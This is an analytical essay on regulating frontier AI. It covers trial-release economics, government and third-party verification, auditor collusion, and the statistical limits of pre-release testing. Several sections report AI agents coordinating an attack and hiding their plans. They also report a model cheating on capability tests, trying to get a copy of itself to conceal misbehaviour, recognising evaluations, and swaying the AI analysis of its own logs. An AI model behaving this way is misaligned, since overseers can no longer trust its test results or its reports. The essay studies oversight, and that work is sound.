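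The probability that a trial reveals whether the system is safe is the square root of the share of users in it, so a trial on 1% of users has a 10% chance of doing so and full release is certain to. The regulator estimates that each trial user costs society a net $10. If the trial shows that the system is safe, releasing it in the second period is worth $1 billion. If the trial reveals nothing, the system stays off the market. The expected net benefit of a trial on *m* million users, in millions of dollars, is 50√*m* − 10*m*, which is largest when *m* is 6.25.

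The table shows what the optimistic developer would do under different policies and what the regulator expects society to gain or lose.

| Policy | Users in first period (millions) | Expected net benefit ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 100 | −2,000 |
| Tax on actual harm | 100 | −500 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |
| Advance tax on expected harm | 20.25 | 22.5 |
| Trial limited by the regulator | 6.25 | 62.5 |

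Under a tax on actual harm, the developer expects to pay $4 per user and earn $10, so it releases the system to everyone at once. If the system proves harmful, the developer withdraws it, but by then the public has suffered a full period of harm. If the developer shared the regulator's beliefs, the same tax would lead it to choose the best trial.

The regulator can instead charge $20 per trial user in advance, based on its own estimate. The developer then loses $10 on each trial user, but it is so confident of a good result that it still runs a trial more than three times as large as it should be. The regulator would have to charge this developer $28 per trial user to get the right size. The charge would have to be $30 for a developer that was certain of safety but only $20 for one that shared the regulator's fears, so every developer would claim to be worried in order to pay less.

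Limiting the size of the trial avoids this problem. The regulator allows 6.25 million users and decides on full release after seeing the result. Every developer in the model wants to reach at least that many users, so all of them run the same trial, and the regulator doesn't need to know what they believe. If the regulator expected less than $10 of harm per user from the start, it would allow full release immediately.

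Limited liability strengthens the case for this policy. Suppose the developer can pay no more than the $10 it earns from each user. Even a developer that sees a 50% chance of harm then expects to pay only $5 per user, less than it earns, so it releases the system to everyone. The limit on the trial works as before because it does not depend on what the developer can pay.

### What the result assumes

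Guerreiro and colleagues call this outcome socially optimal, but they judge it by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's 90% estimate is correct, immediate release would be worth $1.5 billion and the limited trial only about $260 million. The regulator therefore needs to be roughly right about the risk, even though it doesn't need to know what the developer thinks.

In the model, everyone also sees the results of the trial, so the company and the regulator learn the relevant fact together. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast this with the work of Baron and Myerson, in which the company already knows the fact and the regulator has to get the company to reveal it. If a developer could hide a bad result, the regulator would face that same problem and would need some way to compel the developer to disclose the evidence, or to check it.

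The model also assumes that a release can be reversed and that harm rises in proportion to the number of users, so that a trial on 6.25% of users causes 6.25% of the harm. Proportional harm is a reasonable assumption for fraud or political polarisation, two of the harms Guerreiro and colleagues mention. But one trial user might be enough to build a biological weapon, so the regulator would have to choose the users carefully as well as limit their number. A developer also cannot withdraw an AI system that people have already downloaded. If release is irreversible, the regulator in the model runs no trial and approves systems whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm.

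The calculation also assumes a single developer in one country and a regulator that can measure harm and wants what is best for the public. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that companies may capture the regulator and that harm that crosses borders requires international cooperation.

### How earlier versions differed

Guerreiro and colleagues have changed their conclusion more than once since 2023. In the January 2024 version, the developer also chose how novel its system would be, and greater novelty made harm harder to predict. They found that the regulator's approval was not enough, because developers would still build systems that were too risky. Making developers pay for all harm would solve the problem if they could afford it. With limited liability, the best practical policy was compulsory testing combined with liability. This policy came close to the ideal when testing was cheap,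 and it did not require the regulator to approve each release.

The September 2024 version added disagreement about risk, which weakened the case for liability. Guerreiro and colleagues now recommended testing and approval but called this second best, since developers still chose how novel their systems would be. The regulator could not credibly threaten to reject any system with the wrong level of novelty. Suppose a developer builds a system worth $300 million to society when it could have built a safer one worth $500 million. Once the system exists, rejecting it would lose society the $300 million, so the regulator has a reason to approve it.

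By March 2025, Guerreiro and colleagues had taken the AI system as given and concluded that testing and approval reached the best outcome. The May 2026 version does the same. The stronger result therefore comes partly from leaving out the developer's decision about what to build. A regulator that acts only at release does not control that decision. This is a reason to require permission before training, as *Certified Safe* does, or to keep some liability alongside approval.

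### European powers and British tests

The European Union can examine frontier models, but developers do not need its approval before release. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents do not settle the question, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through its API or other technical means, including source code. Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

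The EU meets only part of Guerreiro and colleagues' policy, because it can withdraw a model but does not limit how many people use it first. Guerreiro and colleagues see a closer match in the EU's regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision. But sandboxes are voluntary, so a frontier developer can launch a model without using one.

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to have qualified independent evaluators test those models for large-scale risks. They are exempt if a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a great deal because so few auditors are available. The developer still chooses the evaluators, and it does not need to wait for the AI Office's consent before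 releasing the model.

Britain tests models before release but has no law that compels developers to provide them. In late 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly tested what an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 could do in biology, hacking and software development. Voluntary access has limits. The institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards but could not properly test the final version, and it had no power to delay the launch until it could.

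### From voluntary access to compulsory review in America

The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also relies on voluntary agreements. In May it announced expanded testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI (Hatheway, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, 2026).

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 kept government examination of frontier models voluntary. According to MeriTalk, it directs agencies to design a scheme in which developers can let the government examine certain frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance. Two days later, FedScoop reports, Trahan and Obernolte published a draft AI bill for comment, so federal policymakers were considering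 both public and private examination of models in the same week.

The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced on 10 November with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would make government review compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before first releasing them and again before deploying substantially modified versions. They would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

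The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Under the bill, as MeriTalk describes it, the NSA would therefore have to find any problem before the deadline, whereas in modern drug approval the company has to show that its product is safe and effective.

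S.2938, a 2025 Senate bill, would place an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy instead. According to the copy on Congress.wiki, the bill would bar developers that did not comply from deploying their systems and fine them at least $1 million for each day of violation.

### Can a government find the staff?

A public authority would compete with private auditors for the same few experts. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that private owners hold almost 80% of the world's AI computing power. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022 and nothing similar exists for AI.

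An AI authority would need far fewer people, because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose it assigned 20 examiners to each of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index and spent $1 million a year on each examiner. The 180 examiners would cost $180 million a year, compared with the roughly $2.68 billion that Senate appropriators have proposed for the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in 2027. Recruiting the right people would be harder than funding them, since government pay rules may not allow such salaries. The authority could also appoint outside experts, as the EU can, but it would have to check them for the same conflicts of interest as any private verifier.

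### Delay, and what happens when the government is late

For a model expected to earn $10 billion a year, a 30-day review postpones about $820 million in revenue. If the developer substantially modified the model six times a year and each modification needed a 30-day review, the reviews would take up about half the year. A broad definition of "substantial" could discourage safety fixes, because an improved safeguard might have to wait for review while the weaker version stayed in use.

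The regulator can reduce the delay by starting during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes, and by giving small changes a shorter review. Guerreiro and colleagues' policy also allows immediate release when the expected harm is low. Carpenter and Ezell add that most of the cost of drug approval comes from the experiments done before the agency decides, so a faster decision would save only part of it.

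The American AI Security Act also protects developers by letting them deploy a model if the government's review is late. But if the NSA has enough staff to finish ten reviews on time and developers submit fifteen models, five could be deployed without a completed review. Developers would also have a reason to submit their models when the agency was busy. If the law instead barred release until the review was complete, understaffing would delay developers, including those with safe models.

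The FDA faced a similar deadline under its old 60-day rule. Frances Kelsey, the official who kept thalidomide off the American market, repeatedly asked the manufacturer for more data, and each request restarted the clock. If the NSA could not restart the clock when a submission was incomplete, developers could benefit from sending information late. But if it could do so whenever it liked, the deadline would do little to limit how long a review took.

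### Political control and capture

A government that can block a model might also use that power to delay a company that had criticised it, or to hurry through a model that its own agencies wanted. The NSA has a particular conflict of interest, because it spies on foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones. A model that is good at finding security flaws could endanger the public and still be useful to the agency reviewing it.

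In May, when the White House was considering putting intelligence officials in charge of reviews, Hatheway argued that independent evaluation should also cover matters such as privacy and the reliability of information, which a national security review may leave out. She proposed funding a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits to test models and publish their results.

Such institutes would be more open, but they could not always use classified information. A government could have the NSA test for weapons and cyber risks and a separate regulator decide whether a model may be released. Written reasons and a right of appeal to a court would make favouritism harder, though the court might have to hear some evidence in secret.

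Capture is possible even if developers do not pay the examiners. A public examiner may hope for a job at a developer, and a small agency may depend on developers to explain their own technology. Hatheway notes that CAISI describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and she objects to the White House's plan to design its review with help from the companies under review.

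Rules can reduce these pressures, for example by making examiners wait before joining a company they have reviewed and by having a second team repeat some of the tests. It is harder to stop large developers from using approval to keep out rivals, because they can afford long tests and may welcome requirements that a smaller company cannot meet. However, Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2024 model by Callander and Li in which more competition leaves the regulator with less reliable information, so it approves fewer useful innovations. This happens because established companies in the model share the regulator's preference for only those innovations that improve on the status quo, while new entrants push for approval whenever it benefits them. A regulator that can run its own tests needs to rely less on what either group tells it.

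## Whether a verifier will report what it finds

A verifier, public or private, may find a serious flaw and leave it out of its report or understate it. It may also avoid looking where it expects to find one. Even a verifier that reports in good faith can be wrong because it relied on the developer for its evidence or tools.

### What silence is worth

Jean Tirole set out the standard theory of such collusion in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, an employer hires a supervisor to watch a worker, much as a regulator might use a verifier to watch a developer. The verifier sometimes obtains proof of something the developer wants to hide, such as how little it would cost the developer to be safe. The verifier cannot forge proof, but it can suppress it and claim to have found nothing. If the proof came out, the developer would lose its information rent, which is the extra profit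 it makes because the regulator knows less than it does. It can therefore use some of that profit to pay the verifier to stay silent.

Tirole shows that the regulator loses nothing by choosing terms under which secret deals between the verifier and the developer are never profitable. If the two would make a secret deal under other terms, the regulator could foresee it and write the same outcome into the contracts openly. The verifier stays honest only if it earns more by reporting than the developer would pay for its silence.

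Suppose a verifier finds a flaw that would delay a launch and cost the developer $50 million. The developer would pay up to that amount to hide the flaw, but it might have to disguise the payment as a consulting contract with real work attached. If the verifier gains only half of what the developer spends, it gains at most $25 million by staying silent. The regulator can offer a reward of just over $25 million for reporting the flaw. If the regulator expects to discover one in five concealed flaws, it can instead threaten a penalty of just over $125 million for concealment, or combine a $5 million reward with a penalty of just over $100 million.

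These sums dwarf the fee for an audit, and few small nonprofits could pay a penalty of $125 million.

The regulator can also make silence less valuable to the developer. In the earlier example of a menu for two developers, a low-cost developer would pay up to 12.5 to keep its costs secret if the modest option required safety level 5, but only 5.56 if it required level 3.33. The risk of collusion therefore gives the regulator another reason to ask less of high-cost developers, which makes them less safe. A better method is to send in several verifiers. If three verifiers each hold proof of the $50 million flaw, the developer has to buy off all three, and a reward of just over $8.3 million for each is enough to prevent collusion.

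Because a developer can hire a different verifier next year, it rarely needs to bribe the current one. If a verifier earns $300,000 a year from a client it expects to keep for ten years, the client can legally threaten it with a loss of $3 million. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

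### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to change these incentives comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since the 1990s, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to commission yearly audits from private firms. The plants chose and paid their auditors, who measured emissions and reported to the state's pollution control board.

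Under the existing system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Their readings clustered just below the limit.

Duflo and her colleagues worked with the pollution board for two years on 473 plants. They left about half of them under the old rules and changed four things for the rest:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
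- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- A separate technical team revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the technical team.

Under the old rules, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The reform cut this by 80%, to roughly 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

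The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the board was also most likely to punish. This result matters because the more truthful reports could have gone unread.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how well any one of them would work alone.

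### From 473 plants to a handful of developers

Paying auditors from a central fund would be easy to copy. Two AAL-2 audits a year for each of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index would cost the fund about $18 million a year at the lowest estimate.

Random assignment helps less when there are few auditors to choose from. If only three are qualified, a developer can guess the next one correctly a third of the time, and more often if a conflict of interest rules one out. But the lottery in Gujarat also stopped plants from choosing their own auditors, and a regulator can do the same without a lottery by picking the auditor itself. The regulator can then match the auditor's skills to the model, although developers may lobby for an auditor they like.

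Re-checks are harder to apply to AI audits. In a pollution audit, a second team can put a probe in the same chimney and compare its reading with the auditor's. If an AI auditor reports that it found no universal jailbreak in three weeks and a second team then finds one, the auditor may still have reported honestly, because the second team may only have been luckier or more skilled. Scores on a fixed set of tests and records of who had access to a model are easier to re-check, provided the developer keeps an exact copy of the version the auditor examined.

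Sampling also works less well when a single finding can matter a great deal. Suppose an auditor approves 20 safeguards and a second team re-examines four of them at random. If the auditor falsely approved six, the second team has a 79% chance of picking at least one of the six. If the auditor falsely approved only one, the chance of picking it is 20%, and it could be the safeguard against help with biological weapons. The regulator should therefore have the most important safeguards re-examined every time and sample only the rest.

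Paying auditors for accuracy works only where someone can establish the right answer. A regulator could ensure this by having faults planted in a copy of the model and paying auditors who find them. That would reward skill and effort, but finding planted faults would be little evidence of whether an auditor would report a real one that embarrassed its client.

Many AI evaluators are nonprofits whose staff took the job because they worry about the technology, so they may be more candid than Gujarat's commercial auditors were. Relying on that would still be unwise, because the same auditing firms reported differently when the terms of their work changed.

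### The credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. They used to sell their ratings to investors, but in the 1970s they began charging the companies that issue the bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie used this change as a natural experiment in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). From 1971 to mid-1974, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, and Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings. Once S&P began charging issuers too, the difference disappeared.

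By the 2000s the agencies were rating securities that banks had assembled from home loans. According to the official US inquiry into the financial crisis, 83% of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 later lost it. The conflict of interest contributed to this, but so did the agencies' models, which underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, independent policy analyst Scholl uses the example of credit rating agencies to argue against private verification of AI. When an agency refused to give a package of loans the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient competitor. Strict agencies lost business at once, while lax ones faced penalties only about a decade later, and those penalties never threatened their survival. Scholl expects AI verifiers to behave the same way, meeting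 the government's minimum standard and otherwise competing on speed and cost.

Scholl sees another weakness in the plan from Fathom, the nonprofit behind the original version of California's SB 813. Under that plan, a verifier can only withhold certification, and it loses a client if it does, whereas Hadfield and Clark would let a verifier fine a developer. Scholl also doesn't expect customers to insist on strict verifiers. The buyer of a building wants a strict fire inspection because a fire would burn the buyer's own property, but most victims of an AI disaster might never have bought the product.

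Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, shares some of this concern. He told CNBC (2026) that without government oversight, verifiers could come to depend on the developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Scholl responds that the agencies had government certification too.

However, certification brought the rating agencies little supervision. A 2006 US law barred the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. The FRONTIER Act would have the government approve a verifier's methods and revoke its licence if it missed failures. The comparison is therefore weaker than Scholl suggests, unless officials don't use those powers, in which case it is nearly exact.

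Scholl also objects to random assignment, the obvious way to stop developers from shopping for lenient verifiers, because it would end the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. In Gujarat, auditors no longer competed for plants, but pay for accuracy still gave them a reason to measure well.

Assignment is also hard to get through a legislature. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate new securities of this kind. The final law ordered only a study, and the SEC never adopted the scheme.

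### What each remedy removes

| Remedy | What it takes away from the developer | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A levy or the regulator pays | The power to cut off the verifier's income | Control over access, and offers of jobs or other work |
| The regulator assigns the verifier | The choice of a lenient one | Pressure after the verifier arrives |
| Rotation | The promise of a long relationship | Pressure during the term, and a loss of expertise at the end |
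| Simultaneous reporting | The chance to change or bury a finished report | Pressure while the verifier is writing it |
| Audits of auditors | Confidence that nobody will discover a deal | Faults that both teams miss |

Some in the industry support paying evaluators from a common fund. Anthropic said in September that evaluators' funding should in the long term come from "pooled or government sources", although it pays Accenture directly for now, as CNBC reports. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists other ties that a fund would not remove, such as shares in a developer, bonuses linked to its results, or hopes of a job there. Brundage and colleagues would therefore impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and developers. They also want standard contract terms, so that a company cannot look for the auditor who accepts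 the weakest ones.

Rotation works only if the developer cannot end the contract early. The client in the earlier example can threaten a loss of $3 million because it decides each year whether to renew. A fixed term of three years that nobody can shorten or extend removes that threat. In financial auditing, the EU generally makes large companies change their audit firm after ten years, while the United States requires only a new lead partner after five. Ten years would be too long for AI, but a verifier that leaves after one year may only just have learned how the company works.

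The FRONTIER Act would require simultaneous reporting from IVOs, which would change today's practice. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to review and approve the post. METR disclosed this arrangement at the top of the page. It reported that the model cheated on METR's tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. OpenAI therefore allowed at least one unflattering result, but readers cannot know whether it removed others.

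Developers need a chance to correct factual errors in a verifier's draft report. A regulator could allow this and still see what changed by requiring the verifier to file both the draft and the final report.

Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking companies to admit several evaluation groups, give each the same access as the companies' own safety staff, and leave the evaluators in full editorial control. A company would then have to pay more for silence, as in the example with three verifiers. More outsiders would also know the company's secrets, and developers already worry about leaks.

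### An investigation OpenAI did not pay for

None of the remedies in the table gives the verifier a right to see anything. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much that matters, because METR needed OpenAI's records even though it took no payment from OpenAI for the work. It did not need the money, having recently raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, according to CNBC.

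The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes the terms OpenAI set for three outside researchers. OpenAI invited them for two days from 29 July and later asked them back twice, for six days in total. They could read the AI agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. The agents had been breaking into systems for two months, but the researchers could study only part of what the agents did during the week of the attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, said they understood how the agents organised themselves only on the researchers' last day.

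METR's 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), revealed how the agents had coordinated the attack and tried to keep their plans secret. OpenAI supported its publication and released its own 38-page report, which covered the whole two months in less depth. On this evidence, METR was willing to report findings damaging to OpenAI, although the restrictions affected what it could find.

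Buck Shlegeris heads Redwood Research, the nonprofit where one of the investigators worked. He told The Indian Express that the investigation had arguably left out the most important part, in which the agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI had a legitimate reason for some limits, because the executive in charge of safety research wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. No public evidence shows that the company chose the week in order to hide the rest, but an outsider cannot rule it out.

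METR also had to consider its future access. In a footnote to the report, the researchers say that their work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". This is the same pressure a paid auditor feels over its next contract, and a levy would not remove it. The law would have to give verifiers a right to enter and to widen their inquiry when they find something unexpected.

OpenAI kept much of this control in the agreements it signed with four evaluators in November. In many cases it approves each member of the evaluator's team and chooses which employees the team may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) An evaluator that must submit names for approval may hesitate to propose someone who has criticised OpenAI.

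### The October dismissals

A developer can also affect what verifiers learn through its employees. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

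The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals. OpenAI accuses the three of mishandling sensitive information and says it did not dismiss them over safety concerns or for speaking out (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Its inquiry followed a September press report about the design of its model Astra. The Wall Street Journal reports that security staff suspected the three of leaking design secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set their messages to him to disappear. OpenAI says it had not approved the messaging app they used, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

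The researchers deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies being the newspaper's source. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He says the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from it first. Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove this access.

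The public evidence does not settle who is right. Each side has an interest in its own version, and OpenAI may have legal reasons for not publishing details. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. Employees who do not know why OpenAI fired Korbak cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, so the easiest choice is to avoid them all.

In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three safety researchers OpenAI fired asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's main recommendations, which included keeping its promise to embed outside evaluators. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it, and he looks for actions that would require the company to give something up.

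Anthropic has adopted a rule of the kind the letter requests. According to The Wall Street Journal, its employees should share information with METR except in listed categories, such as model architecture. The company can still withhold information by listing it. But with a written list, employees know what they may say, and a court or regulator could more easily tell whether a later dismissal was punishment for talking to a verifier.

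### Blind spots that verifier and developer share

An honest verifier with full access can still miss what the developer missed, particularly if both rely on the same AI models. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a method that engineers use for backup systems that fail together. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that the developer and the auditor miss a fault, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The probability that both miss it is

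*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If a developer and an auditor each miss a fault 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, both miss it 5.5% of the time (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09). The correlation cuts the share of the developer's missed faults that the auditor catches from 90% to 45%.

Adding auditors with the same weakness barely helps. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, some faults are invisible to everyone who uses the shared technology, about 5.3% of all faults with these numbers. A second auditor of the same kind reduces the share that everyone misses from 5.5% to just under 5.3%, and a hundred more cannot lower it further. One auditor using different technology could reduce it to 1%. The same problem weakens the case for using several verifiers to prevent collusion, because a verifier can't report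 a fault it didn't detect.

The Hugging Face investigation ran into this risk. OpenAI gave the team more than 1,000 very long transcripts, too many for three people to read in six days. *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. The team did not notice it lying but was not confident that it would have detected a lie. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the AI analysis. Nobody has measured the correlation in this case, so the 5.5% is only an illustration.

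Ghanem and Al-Bander would grade an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how much technology it shares with the system it examines, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence, then give the whole audit the lowest of the three grades. By that rule, METR's refusal of payment could not make up for conclusions that rested only on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the logs. Nor could public funding and a strong licence make up for a future verifier's use of the developer's own model to do its work.

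A verifier could use a rival developer's model instead, but OpenAI would probably not want its logs to reach Anthropic or Google. An openly available model running on OpenAI's premises would avoid that, though it might be less capable. People can also re-read a random sample of the transcripts. If the AI had misread 10% of them, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one it misread, and a careful reader would have a good chance of noticing.

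Even a verifier that shares no technology with the developer would probably not get down to 1%. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a classic experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same software. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance, because some inputs were hard for all the programmers.

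## What verification before release can establish

Even an honest verifier with full access and its own tools can test a model only a limited number of times, in conditions it has set up itself, and before most of the model's eventual users have tried it.

### What a clean set of tests proves

If a model fails on a share *p* of requests, it has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing all of *n* independent tests. Statisticians usually call a result implausible if it had less than a 5% chance of occurring, and passing every test becomes that unlikely once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about a million failures.

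The true failure rate may be much lower, but the tests cannot show it. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the verifier would need 3 billion tests without a failure. Computers could run that many, but there would be too many answers for experts to read.

The tests also have to be independent. If the 3,000 prompts are rewordings of 30 basic questions, they may provide little more evidence than 30 tests would, and the bound after 30 clean tests is nearly 1 in 10.

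Random tests also provide better evidence of how a model responds to ordinary users than to attackers. Suppose a model complies with 1 in 100,000 variations of a dangerous request. A verifier that tries 3,000 of them has a 97% chance of finding nothing. A criminal whose software tries 200,000 has an 86% chance of finding at least one that works, unless somebody notices and cuts off his access. Expert testers who search the way a criminal would provide better evidence, but they may fail to find a way in because they lacked skill or time.

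### What a pass is worth

A regulator has to decide whether to trust a model that has passed a test. Suppose 10% of new models are unsafe, and the test catches 80% of the unsafe ones but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are unsafe, and 20 of those pass. Of the 900 safe models, 810 pass. So 20 of the 830 models that pass are unsafe, or 2.4%.

The table shows what happens if unsafe models get better at avoiding detection.

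| Unsafe models caught | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a passed model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| 40% | 60 | 810 | 6.9% |
| 10% | 90 | 810 | 10% |

In the last row, the test flags unsafe models no more often than safe ones, so the regulator learns nothing from a pass.

A test that cuts the risk that a model is unsafe from 10% to 2.4% is worth having, but the remaining risk accumulates across models. If nine developers each released four models a year and all 36 had passed, the chance that at least one was unsafe would be 58%. If the remaining risk were 6.9% per model, that chance would be 92%.

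Even a model that fails the test is more likely to be safe than unsafe, because the test flags 90 safe models and 80 unsafe ones. Developers would therefore have good grounds to appeal, and a regulator that lost many appeals might start to discount the test.

All these figures depend on the regulator's starting assumption that 10% of models are unsafe, and nobody knows the true share for frontier models. If only 1% were unsafe, a model that passed would have a 0.2% chance of being unsafe. If half were, the chance would be 18%.

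A second test of the same quality would reduce the 2.4% to about 0.5% if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. But if it missed the same 20 unsafe models and wrongly flagged another 10% of the safe ones, it would remove only safe models, and the chance that a model that passed both tests was unsafe would rise to 2.7%.

### Models that recognise a test

Two tests might miss the same models if those models can detect that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass any number of tests.

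METR (2026) observed "substantial situational awareness" in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw it reason about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR did not measure how much recognising a test changed the model's results, so the halved detection rate in the table is an assumption.

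METR was partly reassured because the model misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI noticed and reported it, which suggests that the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But if the next model appears to misbehave less, it may be better behaved or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional evaluation before release cannot distinguish these cases, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. The reassurance also assumes that subtle misconduct is about as visible as crude cheating. METR's own tests mostly measured what the model could do rather than what it was inclined to do.

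For now, testers can often learn about a model's intentions from its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. METR credits OpenAI with not training the model against this reasoning, since a model penalised for stating a bad intention might learn to leave it out. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI now wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further work. OpenAI also wants to keep the automated graders used in training from seeing the chain of thought. Both rules are needed, because developers could otherwise get below the threshold by training models not to mention that they had recognised a test, even though the models still recognised it.

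### Three results from one evaluation

METR also tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's capability. It usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

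The model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests or using forbidden methods, and METR's result depended on how it counted those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

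There is a case for each method of scoring attempts in which a model breaks the rules. Counting them as failures reflects that the model didn't do the task, but may understate its ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding a flaw in the test. Excluding them seems neutral, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The top of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

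METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Its earlier estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was much tighter, at 162 minutes with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

If a law required stricter safeguards for models with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the first method and covered under the other two. A developer and a regulator could each choose a defensible method and reach opposite conclusions. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the choice of prompts could also determine whether the law covered a model.

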